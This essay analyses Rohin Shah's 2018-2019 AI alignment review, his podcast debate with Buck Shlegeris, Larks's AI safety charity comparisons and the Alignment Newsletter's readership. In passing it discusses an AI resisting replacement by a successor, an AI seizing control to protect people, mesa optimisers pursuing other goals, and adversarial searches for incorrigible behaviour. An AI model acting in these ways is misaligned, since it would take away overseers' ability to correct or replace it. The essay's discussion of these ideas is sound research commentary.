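Shah began with the traditional argument for AI risk, which holds that others cannot trick a powerful AI out of its resources, so its choices must look like those of an expected utility maximiser, and a maximiser with the wrong goal is dangerous. Shah answered that an AI need not have a utility function except in an empty sense. He explained why in the Future of Life Institute's *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment in 2018 and 2019*, a podcast episode from April 2020. Even a robot that only twitches maximises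 some utility function over whole histories of the universe, one that ranks each twitch as the best possible move and the moment when someone smashes the robot as the right time to break. If every behaviour maximises something, we cannot predict whether an AI will seek power just from knowing that it maximises utility. Shah still thought there were strong intuitive reasons to expect goal-directed AI.

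He turned next to mesa optimisation, in which a training process searches for a good system and finds one that runs its own search, possibly in pursuit of a different goal. In his conference talk, Shah illustrated this with a search for programs that play noughts and crosses. The search might find a program that works out the best move in every position. If that program then played Connect Four, it might keep looking for three in a row and lose badly. Researchers use "outer alignment" for the problem of choosing the right training goal and "inner alignment" for the problem of getting the trained system to adopt that goal.

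In the value learning section, Shah repeated the argument that behaviour does not show which actions reflect people's values and which are mistakes, and concluded that ambitious value learning is hard. To do better than people, a system that learns only from their demonstrations has to recognise their mistakes. Giving it a detailed model of people creates further problems. The system could use the model to produce answers that testers like, so agreement with human judgement would no longer show that it was safe. A bug would be more likely to make the system pursue suffering, because it would already contain that concept. A sufficiently faithful model of a person might also be able to suffer.

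One commenter asked what would go wrong if an AI treated everything people do as an expression of their values. Shah replied that this amounts to imitating people, and that the hard part is outperforming them. He allowed that an AI might do this by learning from people's judgements, if people are better at judging outcomes than at producing them.

Shah then covered two defences of value learning. The first is that an imperfect utility function might be enough, since people learn one another's values fairly well without a perfect theory. But they do so in ordinary situations, and a powerful AI would probably create extraordinary ones. One research agenda was to extract people's partial preferences from their mental models and combine them into a full utility function, while respecting what they want their preferences to be. The second defence, developed by Stuart Russell in *Human Compatible*,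 is to leave the AI uncertain about what people want, so that it has a reason to ask and to act cautiously. This works only if the AI includes the right answer among the possibilities it considers and interprets human behaviour correctly, and the AI still acts like any other maximiser once it has nothing left to learn.

Shah introduced intent alignment in the next section, on robustness. Avoiding every mistake, even during training, would take either a formal definition of a mistake or an overseer who catches each one in time, which Shah called "prohibitively hard". He added in the short version that humans don't meet such a standard either. He therefore proposed the narrower aim of preventing catastrophic mistakes by making the AI intent aligned. He covered this in 73 words, using the last 19 to say that the goal "avoids many of the pitfalls" of designing an AI with the right utility function.

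Shah presented corrigibility as one promising way for an AI to be intent aligned. It needs only modest intelligence and no expertise in a particular field, and he repeated the hope that it would reinforce itself. But he thought an AI could be aligned without being corrigible. For example, an AI that worked out people's true utility function might take control from them to make them safer. On this view, ambitious value learning is a difficult way to achieve intent alignment as well as an alternative to it.

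Ordinary training only makes good behaviour likely on average, and even one failure of corrigibility could be too many. Shah described a proposal to train an adversary to look for situations in which the AI would act incorrigibly, and then train the AI not to act that way. The short version makes explicit that the adversary should be more capable than the system it is testing, so researchers need methods that work beyond human ability, such as iterated amplification and debate.

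Repeating a method can also compound its risks, as Shah showed with an older idea called quantilization. The system picks at random from, say, the best fifth of the actions a safer policy might take, which can multiply the chance of disaster by at most five. If the safer policy fails at most 1% of the time, the limit rises to 5% after one round and 25% after two. A third round would raise it to 125%, which no longer limits the risk.

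Amplification and debate both depend on the factored cognition hypothesis, that a huge tree of people, each doing a small piece of work, could carry out any task that matters. Shah thought the two methods would probably succeed or fail together. Both methods would also benefit from universality, meaning that a supervisor knows everything the supervised system knows. In the talk, Shah imagined an AI that writes a novel by copying passages from five books in a large library. An ordinary supervisor would have to search the whole library to catch the copying, but a supervisor with universality would already know about it. Shah then turned to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained models.

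### The space each topic received

The table gives approximate word counts for the main headings of the long version.

| Heading | Words | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Basic analysis of AI risk | 1,130 | 14% |
| Agency and optimization | 765 | 9% |
| Value learning | 1,120 | 14% |
| Robustness | 1,250 | 15% |
| Scaling to superhuman abilities | 920 | 11% |
| Universality | 370 | 5% |
| Interpretability | 190 | 2% |
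| Impact regularization | 255 | 3% |
| Causal modeling | 215 | 3% |
| Oracles | 85 | 1% |
| Decision theory | 210 | 3% |
| Strategy and coordination | 1,170 | 14% |
| AI progress | 245 | 3% |
| Field building | 230 | 3% |

Shah wrote little about intent alignment itself, but much of the review builds on it. Intent alignment, corrigibility, worst-case guarantees, scaling and universality together take up about 2,100 words, which is a quarter of the long version and nearly twice the space given to value learning. The two defences of value learning take up about 515 words in total, including the objections to each, so Shah did not dismiss them without discussion.

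Some sections are thin because Shah hadn't been reading much about their topics. He hadn't kept up with interpretability, and recommended one paper as a place to start. He didn't follow decision theory closely either, so he mostly listed posts by the position they took. About 90 of the 210 words under that heading describe an unrelated design for an AI that works inside a sealed box, which didn't fit anywhere else. He did explain embedded agency, as he had in the newsletter.

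### Was it advocacy?

Shah again aimed for summaries that authors would accept, and put any opinion of his own in italics. Many of these asides also use the first person. Five of the first-person remarks in the long version take a side on how to approach alignment:

- He did not agree that powerful AI had to wait for answers to the core questions of the value-synthesis agenda.
- He thought it was too hard to avoid every mistake.
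- He did not feel the force of the intuition that corrigibility is an unnatural kind of thinking, which machine learning is unlikely to find.
- He did not consider it a critical objection that machine learning would pick up the wrong idea of corrigibility, because adversarial training is meant to find such cases.
- He thought that reliably finding the situations in which an AI is incorrigible would achieve much of what the full amplification programme promises.

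All five favour the same route. Readers can easily recognise them as Shah's views and discount them. The sentence about avoiding pitfalls is harder to discount because it has no "I think", source or reasons. It restates the contrast Shah had drawn in issue 33 of the newsletter, where it was labelled "Rohin's opinion". Readers have to work out from the value learning section which pitfalls he meant and whether intent alignment avoids them.

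Shah also tended to give one side the last word. He described three objections to corrigibility in about 100 words and followed each with a reply; the replies total about 85 words. He spent about 50 words on the doubts about factored cognition, that hard problems need a large context or a flash of insight, and about as many on a reply. He ended his discussion of the adequate utility function with his own disagreement, and his discussion of uncertainty with the point that the method requires too much computation.

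Shah left out Dai's objections to the intent framing where they would matter most. Early in the long version, he mentioned that AI might lock in philosophical mistakes, hand people technologies they aren't ready for, or amplify human weaknesses. But when he introduced intent alignment more than 2,000 words later, he didn't ask whether an AI that was trying to help could still do these things.

So the review argues for a direction, though mildly and with a fair amount of disclosure. The long version includes serious defences of value learning and shows that people disagreed about corrigibility. The short version makes a stronger case. In the long version, Shah wrote that researchers "could" aim for intent alignment, but in the short one he wrote that it seems like "we need to". He also dropped the objections to corrigibility. But he weakened the case for factored cognition by keeping the doubts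 about it and dropping the reply. Although Shah had warned that the short version did not try to represent different points of view accurately, he sent it to subscribers as issue 84 of the newsletter on 29 January 2020.

### Reposts, links and a rearrangement

The short version also appeared on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. The person who posted it there, under the title *AI Alignment 2018 2019 Review*, called Shah's work an "amazing summary" and recommended reading the whole thing. MIRI mentioned the "in-depth" review in its *February 2020 Newsletter* (2020). The Forum's moderators curated it, saying such work was crucial for keeping a common record of progress.

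People kept using Shah's review as a reference. The Long-Term Future Fund's grant report of September 2020 links to it, as do overviews of the field from December 2021 and November 2023. LessWrong users vote on older posts in an annual review, and *2020 Review Article*, a January 2022 guide to the posts with enough votes that year, also links to Shah's review. These links show that people still found the review worth pointing to, but not that they judged its map of the field to be right.

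Shah changed this arrangement in the talk a few months later. He filed intent alignment under value learning, as one of several ways to tell an AI what to do. He also used "corrigibility" as another name for it, although he had carefully separated the two in the review. He now presented adversarial training as a remedy for mesa optimisation.

The case for amplification and debate changed too. Shah now said that an AI that learns from human feedback cannot do better than the people giving the feedback. His example was move 37 in AlphaGo's match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, a winning move that looked crazy to human players. AlphaGo could find it because the rules of Go determine who wins, regardless of what people think of a move. Amplification and debate are supposed to help where no such rule exists, by training an AI to approximate what people would decide if they had a very long time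 to think.

Since intent alignment could be moved so easily from robustness to value learning, its place in the review was probably chosen to make the explanation easier, as Shah had said. In both versions, though, he explained why learning values was difficult before he presented intent alignment, and then turned to amplification and debate.

### Where Shlegeris disagreed

Buck Shlegeris, then a researcher at MIRI, went through the review's topics with Shah for more than two hours on the April podcast. In issue 96 of the newsletter, Shah described the conversation as loosely structured around the review, with a lot more debate.

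Shlegeris objected almost at once that Shah had set up the early arguments for AI risk in a way that made them easy to refute, which he thought was "kind of unfair". Shah replied that the people who made those arguments probably had good reasons, but that what they wrote was often not very good. Shlegeris largely accepted this, and admitted that he had been wrong to find the simple argument from utility maximisation persuasive, which Shah himself had believed for half a year.

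Shlegeris expected to disagree with Shah again about ambitious value learning, but was, if anything, more pessimistic about it. He thought a music enthusiast who spent a week with someone's listening history could probably recommend bands they would like, but he was much less confident that a philosopher who spent a week talking to the same person could answer hard questions about their values. He was happy with intent alignment as the focus, and cited Christiano when he said so. This fits the view that the turn had causes outside Shah's digests, since a MIRI employee named a different source for the same conclusion. But Shlegeris was hardly typical of MIRI, and joked that he was a bad employee because he didn't really understand its research on agency.

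He also pressed an objection to Russell's approach that the review barely covers. Suppose an AI is uncertain about what you value, and you want to replace it with one that infers values by another method. The first AI may resist because it expects its successor to reach conclusions it would consider mistaken. Shah agreed that this holds for an ideal agent in the formal version of the problem, but he was less sure what it implied for real systems.

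Shlegeris wanted to split Shah's robustness heading in two. He expected the rest of the AI industry to solve problems such as learning without dangerous experiments, but he thought inner alignment was at least half of the whole safety problem, and he was not very optimistic about it. He was also more doubtful about impact regularisation, which penalises an AI for having large effects on the world. He guessed that any such penalty would either leave a loophole or make the AI useless. Shah hoped it might still be possible to distinguish seizing resources from ordinary activity, though he wondered whether he and Shlegeris were equally uncertain and Shlegeris just stated it more strongly.

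Shlegeris and Shah had similar views on factored cognition. Shlegeris gave it a 30 to 50% chance of basically working out, and Shah said that after a day's thought he could end up anywhere between 20 and 80%. Shlegeris wanted more groups to test it in competition with Ought, which was already doing so.

Yet Shlegeris put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 50%, while Shah put it at 5%. Shah assumed that AI would improve without a sudden jump and that people concerned about the long-term future would keep working on the problem. Shlegeris gave a 30% chance that good, affordable alignment techniques would be ready in time. Shah thought that was a bit high, so his lower estimate of the risk did not come from greater confidence in alignment research.

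Shah and Shlegeris differed mainly over whether companies and governments would act. Shah expected visible failures, such as AI waiters giving away free meals to earn bigger tips, to push people into fixing the problem. Shlegeris imagined a city government buying planning advice from an AI. The advice might sound excellent but be subtly bad, and the city would have no way to tell and no reason to pay more for a safer product. When Shah offered biosecurity as a risk the world had handled reasonably well, Shlegeris answered that if the world handled AI no better, "there's no way we're okay".

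The review barely covers this question. Shah titled one section "Strategy and coordination", but its 1,170 words are about the pace of AI progress, the role of computing power and forecasting methods. He told Perry, the podcast's host, that plenty of people were working on how to get the world to coordinate, but that little of their work was public.

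## How did the annual charity comparison judge the same research?

Shah left the names of organisations out of his review so that readers would judge the ideas, but Larks needed them because he was advising people on where to give money. Each year he read what AI safety organisations had published, compared it with their budgets and estimated how long their reserves would last. He likened this to the work of GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities, and to that of a securities analyst, a comparison that came from his background in institutional investment. He attributed the gaps in his 2018 coverage partly to starting at a new hedge fund.

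Larks relied mostly on published papers and other public information. He thought that relying on inside information favoured people the evaluator knew socially. He wrote that many funders around San Francisco looked for someone very clever who understood the problem and then backed that person. He saw some merit in this, but worried that it rewarded good talkers and friends. He accepted that his own method favoured established organisations, since new ones have little output to read. He generally did not check proofs, and he trusted researchers to report their simulations honestly.

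He also asked how replaceable a paper was, meaning whether someone with no interest in AI risk would have written it anyway. MIRI's mathematics scored very well on this test, but work that makes today's systems safer often scores badly because companies have their own reasons to do it.

### Budgets and reserves

To judge how urgently an organisation needed money, Larks divided its cash and pledged grants by its planned budget for the coming year. In the 2019 edition, MIRI held about $9.35 million and planned to spend $6.8 million in 2020, which gave it 1.4 years of reserves. Larks called the calculation very naive. A year earlier, he had first subtracted any funding that donors had already committed for the year from the budget, which makes reserves seem to last longer. For example, if donors had promised MIRI $2 million a year, its reserves would have had to cover only $4.8 million a year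 and would have lasted 1.9 years.

Charities like to hold reserves because donations are unpredictable. Larks thought donors should be less keen on reserves, since money in the bank is not paying for research and a rich charity has less need to convince anyone of its value. In 2018 he argued that a year's reserves should be plenty. He imagined a charity that always wanted larger reserves than its donors would fund. It would cut its activities to make the money last, donors would decide that a smaller charity needed smaller reserves, and the cycle would repeat until its budget reached zero, with the money going to groups that spent it faster. By 2019 he had relaxed the limit to about eighteen months. MIRI was just under it, while CHAI, with 2.2 years of reserves, was well over. Larks still gave to CHAI that year and not to MIRI, so reserves did not decide his choice.

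His comparison of output with spending was even rougher. For example, he reviewed nine papers in 2018 from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a small group that studies several threats to humanity. GCRI spent about $140,000 that year, or under $16,000 per paper reviewed. Larks thought it compared very well with Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which had a budget of around $1 million. GCRI then received a $250,000 donation and hired a second full-time employee. In 2019 it spent $250,000 and Larks reviewed three of its papers, or about $83,000 per paper.

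GCRI attributed this partly to timing and partly to a new emphasis on quality, and three papers may be worth more than nine. But the case shows a weakness in the method, because dividing output by budget gives an average, while a donor needs to know what an additional dollar would achieve. Larks had warned in 2018 that small groups often become less productive as they grow.

### A different way to sort the field

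Larks grouped papers by organisation, so arguments that Shah would have put side by side could end up far apart. In the 2018 edition, the case for iterated amplification appears under OpenAI, where Christiano worked, while the case against it appears under MIRI, in a summary of an exchange between Christiano and Yudkowsky. A donor who read only about OpenAI would have missed Yudkowsky's objections. He argued that most ways of combining many copies of a model do not preserve alignment, and that any loss would multiply at every level. He also thought that some problems need one long train of thought, which extra helpers cannot supply, and that the method would need too much human input to be fast enough.

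When Larks did divide research by approach, in 2018, he sorted it by how close the work was to present-day technology. Some researchers try to make current machine-learning systems safer, because they expect advanced AI to develop from them and want feedback on their ideas. Larks suggested that donors who agreed with this approach should lean towards CHAI. Other researchers reason directly about superintelligent AI and the problems that ordinary research will not solve along the way. He suggested that donors who preferred this work should lean towards MIRI, especially for its agent foundations research. He was not sure how to weigh the two approaches against each other.

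This division doesn't match the one Shah was promoting in the same months. Amplification fits both of Larks's descriptions because it uses current machine learning to deal with systems that don't exist yet. CHAI's work on inferring what people want counts as near-term safety, although it belongs to the older programme of learning values that Shah wanted researchers to move away from.

In 2019 Larks began giving each entry a tag, which he said he chose unscientifically. That year's list had 19 tags, including Amplification, Agent Foundations and CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a way for a machine to learn a person's goals by working with them), but none for intent alignment. The table groups the tags he used in that edition and the next. The entries include a few books and news items, and an entry he printed twice in 2019 is counted once.

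| Tags | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Amplification | 2 | 5 |
| Learning values or goals | 4 | 10 |
| Agent foundations and decision theory | 5 | 9 |
| Strategy, politics and forecasting | 30 | 45 |
| Everything else | 51 | 39 |
| Total | 92 | 108 |

Oversight work made up 2% of Larks's entries in 2019 and 5% in 2020, too small a rise to show a trend. Two of the five papers in 2020 came from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which had none with that tag in 2019 or 2021. The tags also undercount the subject, because Larks gave each paper only one. He tagged "AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" as Strategy, though he noted that it was mostly about amplification. He tagged OpenAI's work on training a model to summarise text from human feedback as ValueLearning. Still, value learning had twice as many entries as amplification in both years. In Shah's review, the sections that built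 on intent alignment were nearly twice as long as the one on value learning. Words and entries are different units, but the two digests would have given readers quite different pictures.

In 2020 Larks added a Corrigibility tag and used it once, for a DeepMind paper on avoiding side effects. He dropped it in 2021, when his 21 tags still included Amplification and ValueLearning but still had none for intent alignment. The phrase appears in the 2020 edition in the title of an essay by Christiano on translating between languages when no text exists in both, which Larks tagged Transparency. He had not reviewed *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* in 2018. Donors could therefore follow the methods for years without learning that Christiano had offered a new definition of the problem those methods were meant to solve.

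### Verdicts on the same papers

Larks and Shah sometimes drew different lessons from the same argument. In 2018 Larks called Armstrong and Mindermann's paper on preferences and irrationality excellent. He thought its basic point, that behaviour alone does not reveal values, was quite trivial, but he had not appreciated how much trouble this caused for learning goals from behaviour. He considered the result about simple explanations more important. Shah used the argument against ambitious value learning, while Larks treated it as a problem to fix. Larks concluded that designers would have to build some assumptions about human values into the AI, and suggested looking for them in psychology or evolutionary biology.

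Larks called Shah's *Value Learning* series a nice introduction, though most of what had appeared so far was not that new to him. The following year he gave his highest praise to a paper by Shah and colleagues that tried to learn people's values and biases together. As he described its argument, this is impossible in theory but works in practice if the person is close to rational. He didn't really understand why the method had done so well in the experiments, and he was sceptical of one proposed fix, which relied on having some behaviour known to be fully rational. He pointed out that people are often most irrational about the things that matter most, such as love.

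Larks responded more favorably than Shah to Dai's two neglected problems. He thought they described a sneaky way for human values to be lost to AI systems that otherwise looked extremely corrigible. But he filed the post under Forecasting, where someone looking for objections to corrigibility was unlikely to search.

Larks was most enthusiastic about oversight research in 2018. He called OpenAI's paper on amplification clearly very important, though he wanted an example with a real person in the loop and did not see why the researchers hadn't trained the model on its performance at the subtasks. He thought debate was very clever and compared it to a trial in which two brilliant legal teams have to persuade a simple but trustworthy jury. He was less enthusiastic about recursive reward modelling, which Shah had highlighted. He found the idea itself less newsworthy than the fact that DeepMind's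 safety team was working on it.

Larks had a stock sentence for work he especially admired, saying that overall he thought it was an excellent paper. In 2018 he used it for seven papers, including those on amplification and debate. In 2019 he used it for nine, none of them mainly about oversight. The nine included Shah's paper on biases, a paper on mesa optimisation led by MIRI's Evan Hubinger, and a journalist's introduction to AI risk for the general public. Larks seems to have praised whatever he thought was best each year, and there is little sign that he was promoting amplification.

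By 2020 Larks was reporting theoretical problems with debate. One paper showed that, for a certain class of debates, a debate long enough to lay out the whole truth has a trivial result, but stopping even one step earlier can allow an arbitrarily large error. Some narrower classes did much better. Larks also covered OpenAI's attempts to stop dishonest debaters from exploiting ambiguity, such as by letting the other side cross-examine them. He particularly liked that the researchers described their failed versions as well as the final one.

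None of this could do much for donations to OpenAI or DeepMind, which produced much of the research on oversight. Larks said every year from 2018 to 2020 that they were excellent places to work, but that the small donors he was advising could not meaningfully support them.

### Ought, year by year

The exception was Ought, a San Francisco non-profit that was testing whether people can solve hard problems by splitting them into small pieces. Larks saw it as basically testing Christiano's ideas. If people can't get good answers this way, there is less reason to expect that copies of a model will.

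In 2018 Ought had about half a year of reserves and a projected budget of around $1 million. Larks thought Ought was very valuable and was torn about donating, but admitted that he understood its work less well than other groups' work. He decided that other groups needed the money slightly more.

A year later, Ought had moved from using small questions to produce answers to using them to check existing answers, which is usually easier. Larks, who said he was no expert, suspected that the first plan had gone worse than expected, since Ought reported that the trees of questions had to be extremely large. He did not hold this against Ought, arguing that negative results are useful and that if Christiano's whole idea was wrong, it would be better to find out soon. Ought had 0.7 years of reserves and planned to spend $2.5 million, and this time Larks planned to donate.

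The 2020 edition covered the results of the checking experiments, in which one participant argued honestly about a film review and another tried to mislead the judges. The trees went only two layers below the starting question. Larks found it hard to say what success should look like in such a cut-down test, but the reported performance did not seem that encouraging to him. By then Ought had stopped its experiments with human participants and was building forecasting software and a research assistant based on OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Ought had 2.2 years of reserves and did not want donations from the public.

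The charity comparison was most useful here because Larks backed a test of an idea he liked, said in advance that failure would be informative, and then reported that the result was weak. The newsletter favored new concepts, which made that kind of follow-up less likely there.

### MIRI stops publishing

Larks had supported MIRI for many years before he began to doubt that he could continue. In 2016 MIRI announced that it would do more work connected to mainstream machine learning, and Larks thought this was a mistake. By the 2017 edition he had concluded that little had changed in practice. He called MIRI's work a long-shot bet on its particular view of the future, but considered it basically irreplaceable because hardly anyone else would have produced the same research.

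In November 2018, MIRI announced that "most results discovered within MIRI will remain internal-only" unless it explicitly decided to release them. MIRI had published almost nothing that year. Larks found this very awkward, because his whole method depended on reading the output.

Larks took the case for secrecy seriously. Some discoveries about AI might be dangerous in the wrong hands, and researchers who expected to publish everything might avoid such topics. Donors who insisted on seeing results would be paying people to reveal things that ought to stay private. He thought MIRI was the sort of organisation that might have good reason for extreme secrecy, and if the world needed secret research, he was not sure anyone much better was available to do it.

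But a charity can also keep quiet because it has produced nothing, because its staff enjoy believing they have exciting secrets, or because they are doing something wrong. Donors can't tell these reasons apart from outside, so those who give anyway are relying on trust alone. Larks added that if the best work was hidden, the field would look unproductive to people who might otherwise join it.

He considered several ways donors might justify supporting MIRI despite its secrecy. They could trust researchers of impeccable moral character whose principles they understood, but he did not think the staff of MIRI, or of many other organisations, met that standard. Large donors could read the secret work and vouch for it to small ones, but if MIRI was doing this, it had not said so publicly. Employees might also leak evidence of wrongdoing while protecting dangerous ideas. None of these satisfied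 him, and he decided that he could not donate "in good faith". He also mentioned MIRI's large budget, so secrecy was not his only reason.

Larks made much the same argument in 2019, adding that history has plenty of talented, reclusive teams who spent years on something pointless. MIRI had said that its progress that year was slower than expected, but Larks gave this little weight because he thought such statements mostly reflect how optimistic or salesmanlike an organisation is. A year later, just after he published the 2020 edition, MIRI announced that its main research direction since 2017 had not made enough progress and that it was changing course. Larks added a note saying so. In this case, MIRI's statement about slow progress had been more informative than he allowed. The change of course also offers some support for his caution about funding work he couldn't see, though long-shot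 research often fails in public as well.

### Conclusions in code

Larks wrote his donation decisions in ROT13, a cipher that moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet, so that MIRI becomes ZVEV. Anyone could decode them in seconds, but he wanted readers to reach their own conclusions first, and in 2019 he strongly recommended that they do so.

In 2018 Larks chose CHAI, which he had examined in detail for the first time, and GCRI, which he had supported before. He also planned to pay individual researchers for useful work they had already done, with no application process. In 2019 he chose CHAI again, GCRI with some misgivings, Ought, and the Long-Term Future Fund, a donor-supported fund that makes mostly small grants. He had been sceptical of the fund when it gave rarely and mainly to large organisations, but by 2019 it had new managers and was supporting small projects that individual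 donors could not have found on their own.

These choices don't show a particular commitment to intent alignment. CHAI was the leading centre for research on learning what people want, and Larks backed it in both years because he admired its output and saw few other ways to fund technical work. He added Ought as a second such opportunity. He was choosing among organisations that could use the money, and there were far fewer of those than organisations whose ideas he liked.

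The cipher only partly hides Larks's conclusions, because the reviews above it are full of his opinions. A reader who has been told that one organisation is impressive and another unfocused can roughly guess what the hidden text says. The organisations also had some influence over what he published. Larks sent most of them drafts of their own sections. When the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative asked him to remove its section from the 2018 edition after publication, he reluctantly agreed as a courtesy and withdrew any suggestion that it might be a good place to donate.

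He was open about his connections. He had once been a summer fellow at MIRI, and in 2018 he listed ten organisations where he had friends and advised readers worried about bias to give more weight to the others. In 2019 he declined to evaluate two large funders because of conflicts of interest. By 2021 he had so many conflicts, including some he could not disclose, that he told readers to assume he might have one with any organisation in the review.

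Like Shah, he held back some criticism. He complained in 2018 and 2019 that the field was attracting a lot of poor work, such as papers that amounted to saying machine learning should be used to learn ethics. Most researchers ignored this work. He doubted that this was wise, because people he respected had admired work he thought pointless, and he had heard persuasive attacks on work he admired only by chance. He followed the convention anyway, saying he disliked conflict and did not want to act alone. He let readers know which organisations he would not fund, but seldom identified the papers he thought worthless.

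### Depth and coverage

Alex Flint, who wrote a long response to the 2020 edition, admired Larks for drawing conclusions from so much reading. But Larks had to judge the papers within weeks of the year's end, and Flint doubted that anyone could tell so quickly which ones had what he called depth, meaning that they really advance our understanding of how to build beneficial AI. He thought it was very difficult, even in hindsight, to say which research from 2012 or 2018 had done so.

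Flint disagreed most sharply with Larks about how the field should grow. Larks's model was that researchers find interesting problems, which attracts new people, and then solve them, which brings prestige and attracts more. Flint called this completely wrong. He compared a research field to a company or a large piece of software, where adding people or code usually makes important work harder because few people can ignore the mess that builds up. A commenter replied that noise is less intrusive in research, and that someone at MIRI had told her he hardly read other people's work. Flint then narrowed his claim, saying he was happy to help anyone who sincerely wanted to work on AI safety but was wary of using prestige to draw people in. This position is more plausible, and it is compatible with much of Larks's model.

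Flint did accept Larks's doubts about publishing policy research. Larks thought that pushing for regulation before most AI experts agreed on the need for it could turn them against safety work, and he found that strategy papers rarely changed his mind. So although strategy, politics and forecasting made up more than two-fifths of his entries in 2020, he expected little from much of this work. Flint was also troubled that so many of the best organisations could not use more money. After twenty years, he wrote, the field had neither solved the problem nor found a way to solve it with large sums of money.

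Shah recommended the 2020 edition to anyone who wanted to donate to work on AI alignment or existential risk. He wrote that he looked forward to it every year, and that it starkly showed how much work the newsletter did not cover. Shah concentrated on technical alignment, while Larks reviewed many organisations whose papers never appeared in the newsletter.

Larks also missed some work, since he read with organisations in mind and was more likely to overlook research without an obvious affiliation. After the 2021 edition, a reader asked why it had left out infra-Bayesianism, Kosoy's theory of how an agent can learn when none of its hypotheses describes the world exactly. The 2020 edition had left it out too. Larks replied that, on reflection, it did seem to be affiliated with MIRI, and that he might review it if he had time.

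## Who read these publications, and what did readers say they gained?

Many people who read Shah's newsletter or Larks's reviews may not have been persuaded by them. When Shah recommended Christiano's definition in issue 33, in November 2018, the newsletter had about 700 subscribers, since it had reached 689 by issue 31 and was adding no more than 25 a week. Just over half would have opened the email, so the recommendation reached perhaps 350 to 400 people by email, plus those who saw it online. Some will have skipped it, and others may have found it useful without changing their minds or their plans. There are good figures for how many people saw the newsletter and some evidence of how useful readers found it, but very little evidence of what anyone decided as a result.

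### Who subscribed

The newsletter had 889 subscribers by 5 April 2019, and more than half had joined in just seven of the weeks since its launch. Shah traced some of the sign-ups in those weeks to his own announcement, and others to a tweet by the policy researcher Miles Brundage, a post on the blog Slate Star Codex and Rosie Campbell's blog post about her favourite newsletters. After that, it grew by word of mouth.

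By April 2021 the Alignment Newsletter had 2,443 subscribers. The share who opened a typical issue had fallen from just over 50% to about 39%, but the number of opens had roughly doubled, from about 450 to about 950. The number of people who clicked on a link hardly changed, from around 90 to 130 in 2019 (10 to 15% of subscribers) to around 100 in 2021 (about 4%). Shah suggested that people had less need to click because his summaries now explained more. If so, a growing share of readers knew the research only through his summaries. The open rates are rough, though. Early in the pandemic they alternated between under 20% and over 40%, and Shah did not know why.

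Most subscribers to the Alignment Newsletter did not work in AI safety. Shah estimated in 2019 that even if most technical and policy researchers in the field had signed up, they would account for only 100 to 200 of the 889 subscribers. He also wrote that nearly everyone in the field was reading the newsletter.

To learn about the rest, Shah picked 25 subscribers at random and looked them up. He had met eight and heard of two more. Four belonged to the existential risk community, and two were AI researchers sympathetic to it. Three were students, three were people interested in AI and existential risk, and two were involved with AI start-ups. Six were researchers with no publicly obvious interest in the subject, and he could not easily find the other five. If four in 25 of the 889 belonged to the existential risk community, that would be about 140 people, which fits his estimate, but with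 a sample this small the number could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 320.

Shah found it very hard to explain why people he didn't know had subscribed, since he wrote for technical researchers and left much of the jargon unexplained. The only explanation he found plausible was that the newsletter was easier to follow than he had expected, though he also wondered whether some readers only thought they understood it or enjoyed feeling part of an elite. A second-year college student said that the remark about the elite might apply to them for now, and that they looked up whatever they didn't understand. Another commenter guessed from the size of the effective altruism movement that about 1,000 people might be considering careers in the field, enough to account for the whole subscriber list. Based on the people he had come across, Shah would have guessed 100 to 200.

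Shah was also puzzled that readers so rarely commented. He thought they might treat the newsletter as a reading list and have nothing to add. He might also be right most of the time, since people on the internet tend to point out mistakes, but then he might only be telling readers what they already believed. He thought he was most likely telling people things they hadn't known but agreed with as soon as they heard them, and he suspected that people don't learn much that way. It is therefore hard to tell whether readers who said nothing after issue 33 found his six reasons convincing or were already leaning towards Christiano's view.

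One reader who had commented a few times gave the simpler explanation that email subscribers would never see a comment on LessWrong, and that people who did see it might not care about the paper.

### What newsletter readers valued

The readers who answered Shah's questions in 2019 mostly said the newsletter kept them informed. One said they did not know how they would find all the new papers and posts without it. Several were laypeople who checked it occasionally to keep a general picture of the field, and one of them hoped to skim the archives if they ever took up the work seriously.

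Shah ran a short survey in 2021 and got 66 responses, at least one of them a duplicate. He asked people to rate the newsletter and its parts on a scale from "Useless" to "This is amazing!", which he converted to numbers from one to five.

| What readers rated | Average |
|---|---|
| Newsletter overall | 4.47 |
| Regular summaries | 4.27 |
| Highlights | 4.02 |
| Opinions | 3.95 |
| Source of interesting things to read | 3.91 |
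| Long summaries, with a whole issue on one topic | 3.88 |

Readers rated the newsletter as a whole higher than any of its parts, probably because, as Shah thought, people subscribe for one or two features and care less about the others. He had considered the opinions the key feature, but readers rated them slightly lower on average than the ordinary summaries. Four on this scale means "Keep doing this", so readers don't seem to have disliked the opinions. Still, Shah had made his case for intent alignment in an opinion, and these readers seem to have valued his summaries at least as much as his opinions.

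When readers described the newsletter's value in their own words, they said by far most often that it helped them keep up with the field, especially with articles that were not on the Alignment Forum. Christiano's essay and the value learning series were on the Forum, so regular visitors could have found them without the newsletter.

Less than 3% of subscribers responded to the survey, and anyone who had stopped opening the emails was unlikely to answer, so the ratings are probably too favorable. Shah also thought, based on the names people gave, that people in the field were much more likely to respond than the typical reader. The survey is therefore a poor guide to the average subscriber, though a somewhat better one to the researchers he was writing for.

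### How the newsletter compared with other sources

*Takeaways from a survey on AI alignment resources* (Filan, 2022) compared the newsletter with 23 other ways of learning about alignment, including books, courses, podcasts, talks and conversations. Filan wanted to know how useful his own podcast, AXRP, was, and tried to hide his involvement so it would not affect the answers. The Centre for Effective Altruism helped him shape and promote the survey. The public invitation, *Quick survey on AI alignment resources* (2022), was posted from an anonymous account and invited anyone interested in alignment to take part, so respondents were self-selected.

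In a survey in June and July 2022, 139 people described their involvement in the field, and 99 gave usable ratings. Many of the others had pressed the back button and changed an answer, which corrupted their results. Each person picked the resources they had spent more than 30 minutes on and rated how useful each one was, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely). They also said how likely they were to recommend each one to a friend entering the field and to a paid alignment researcher.

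Filan reported the average rating and a total, which is the average multiplied by the number of raters. A widely used resource can therefore have a high total even if people found it only fairly useful. The groups in the table overlap.

| Group | Highest total | Newsletter's total | Highest average | Newsletter's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 80,000 Hours podcast, 167 | 117 | AI Safety Camp, 3.4 | 2.5 or below |
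| People trying to enter the field | 80,000 Hours podcast, 95 | 76 | AI Safety Camp and a machine-learning bootcamp, 3.5 | Below 2.7 |
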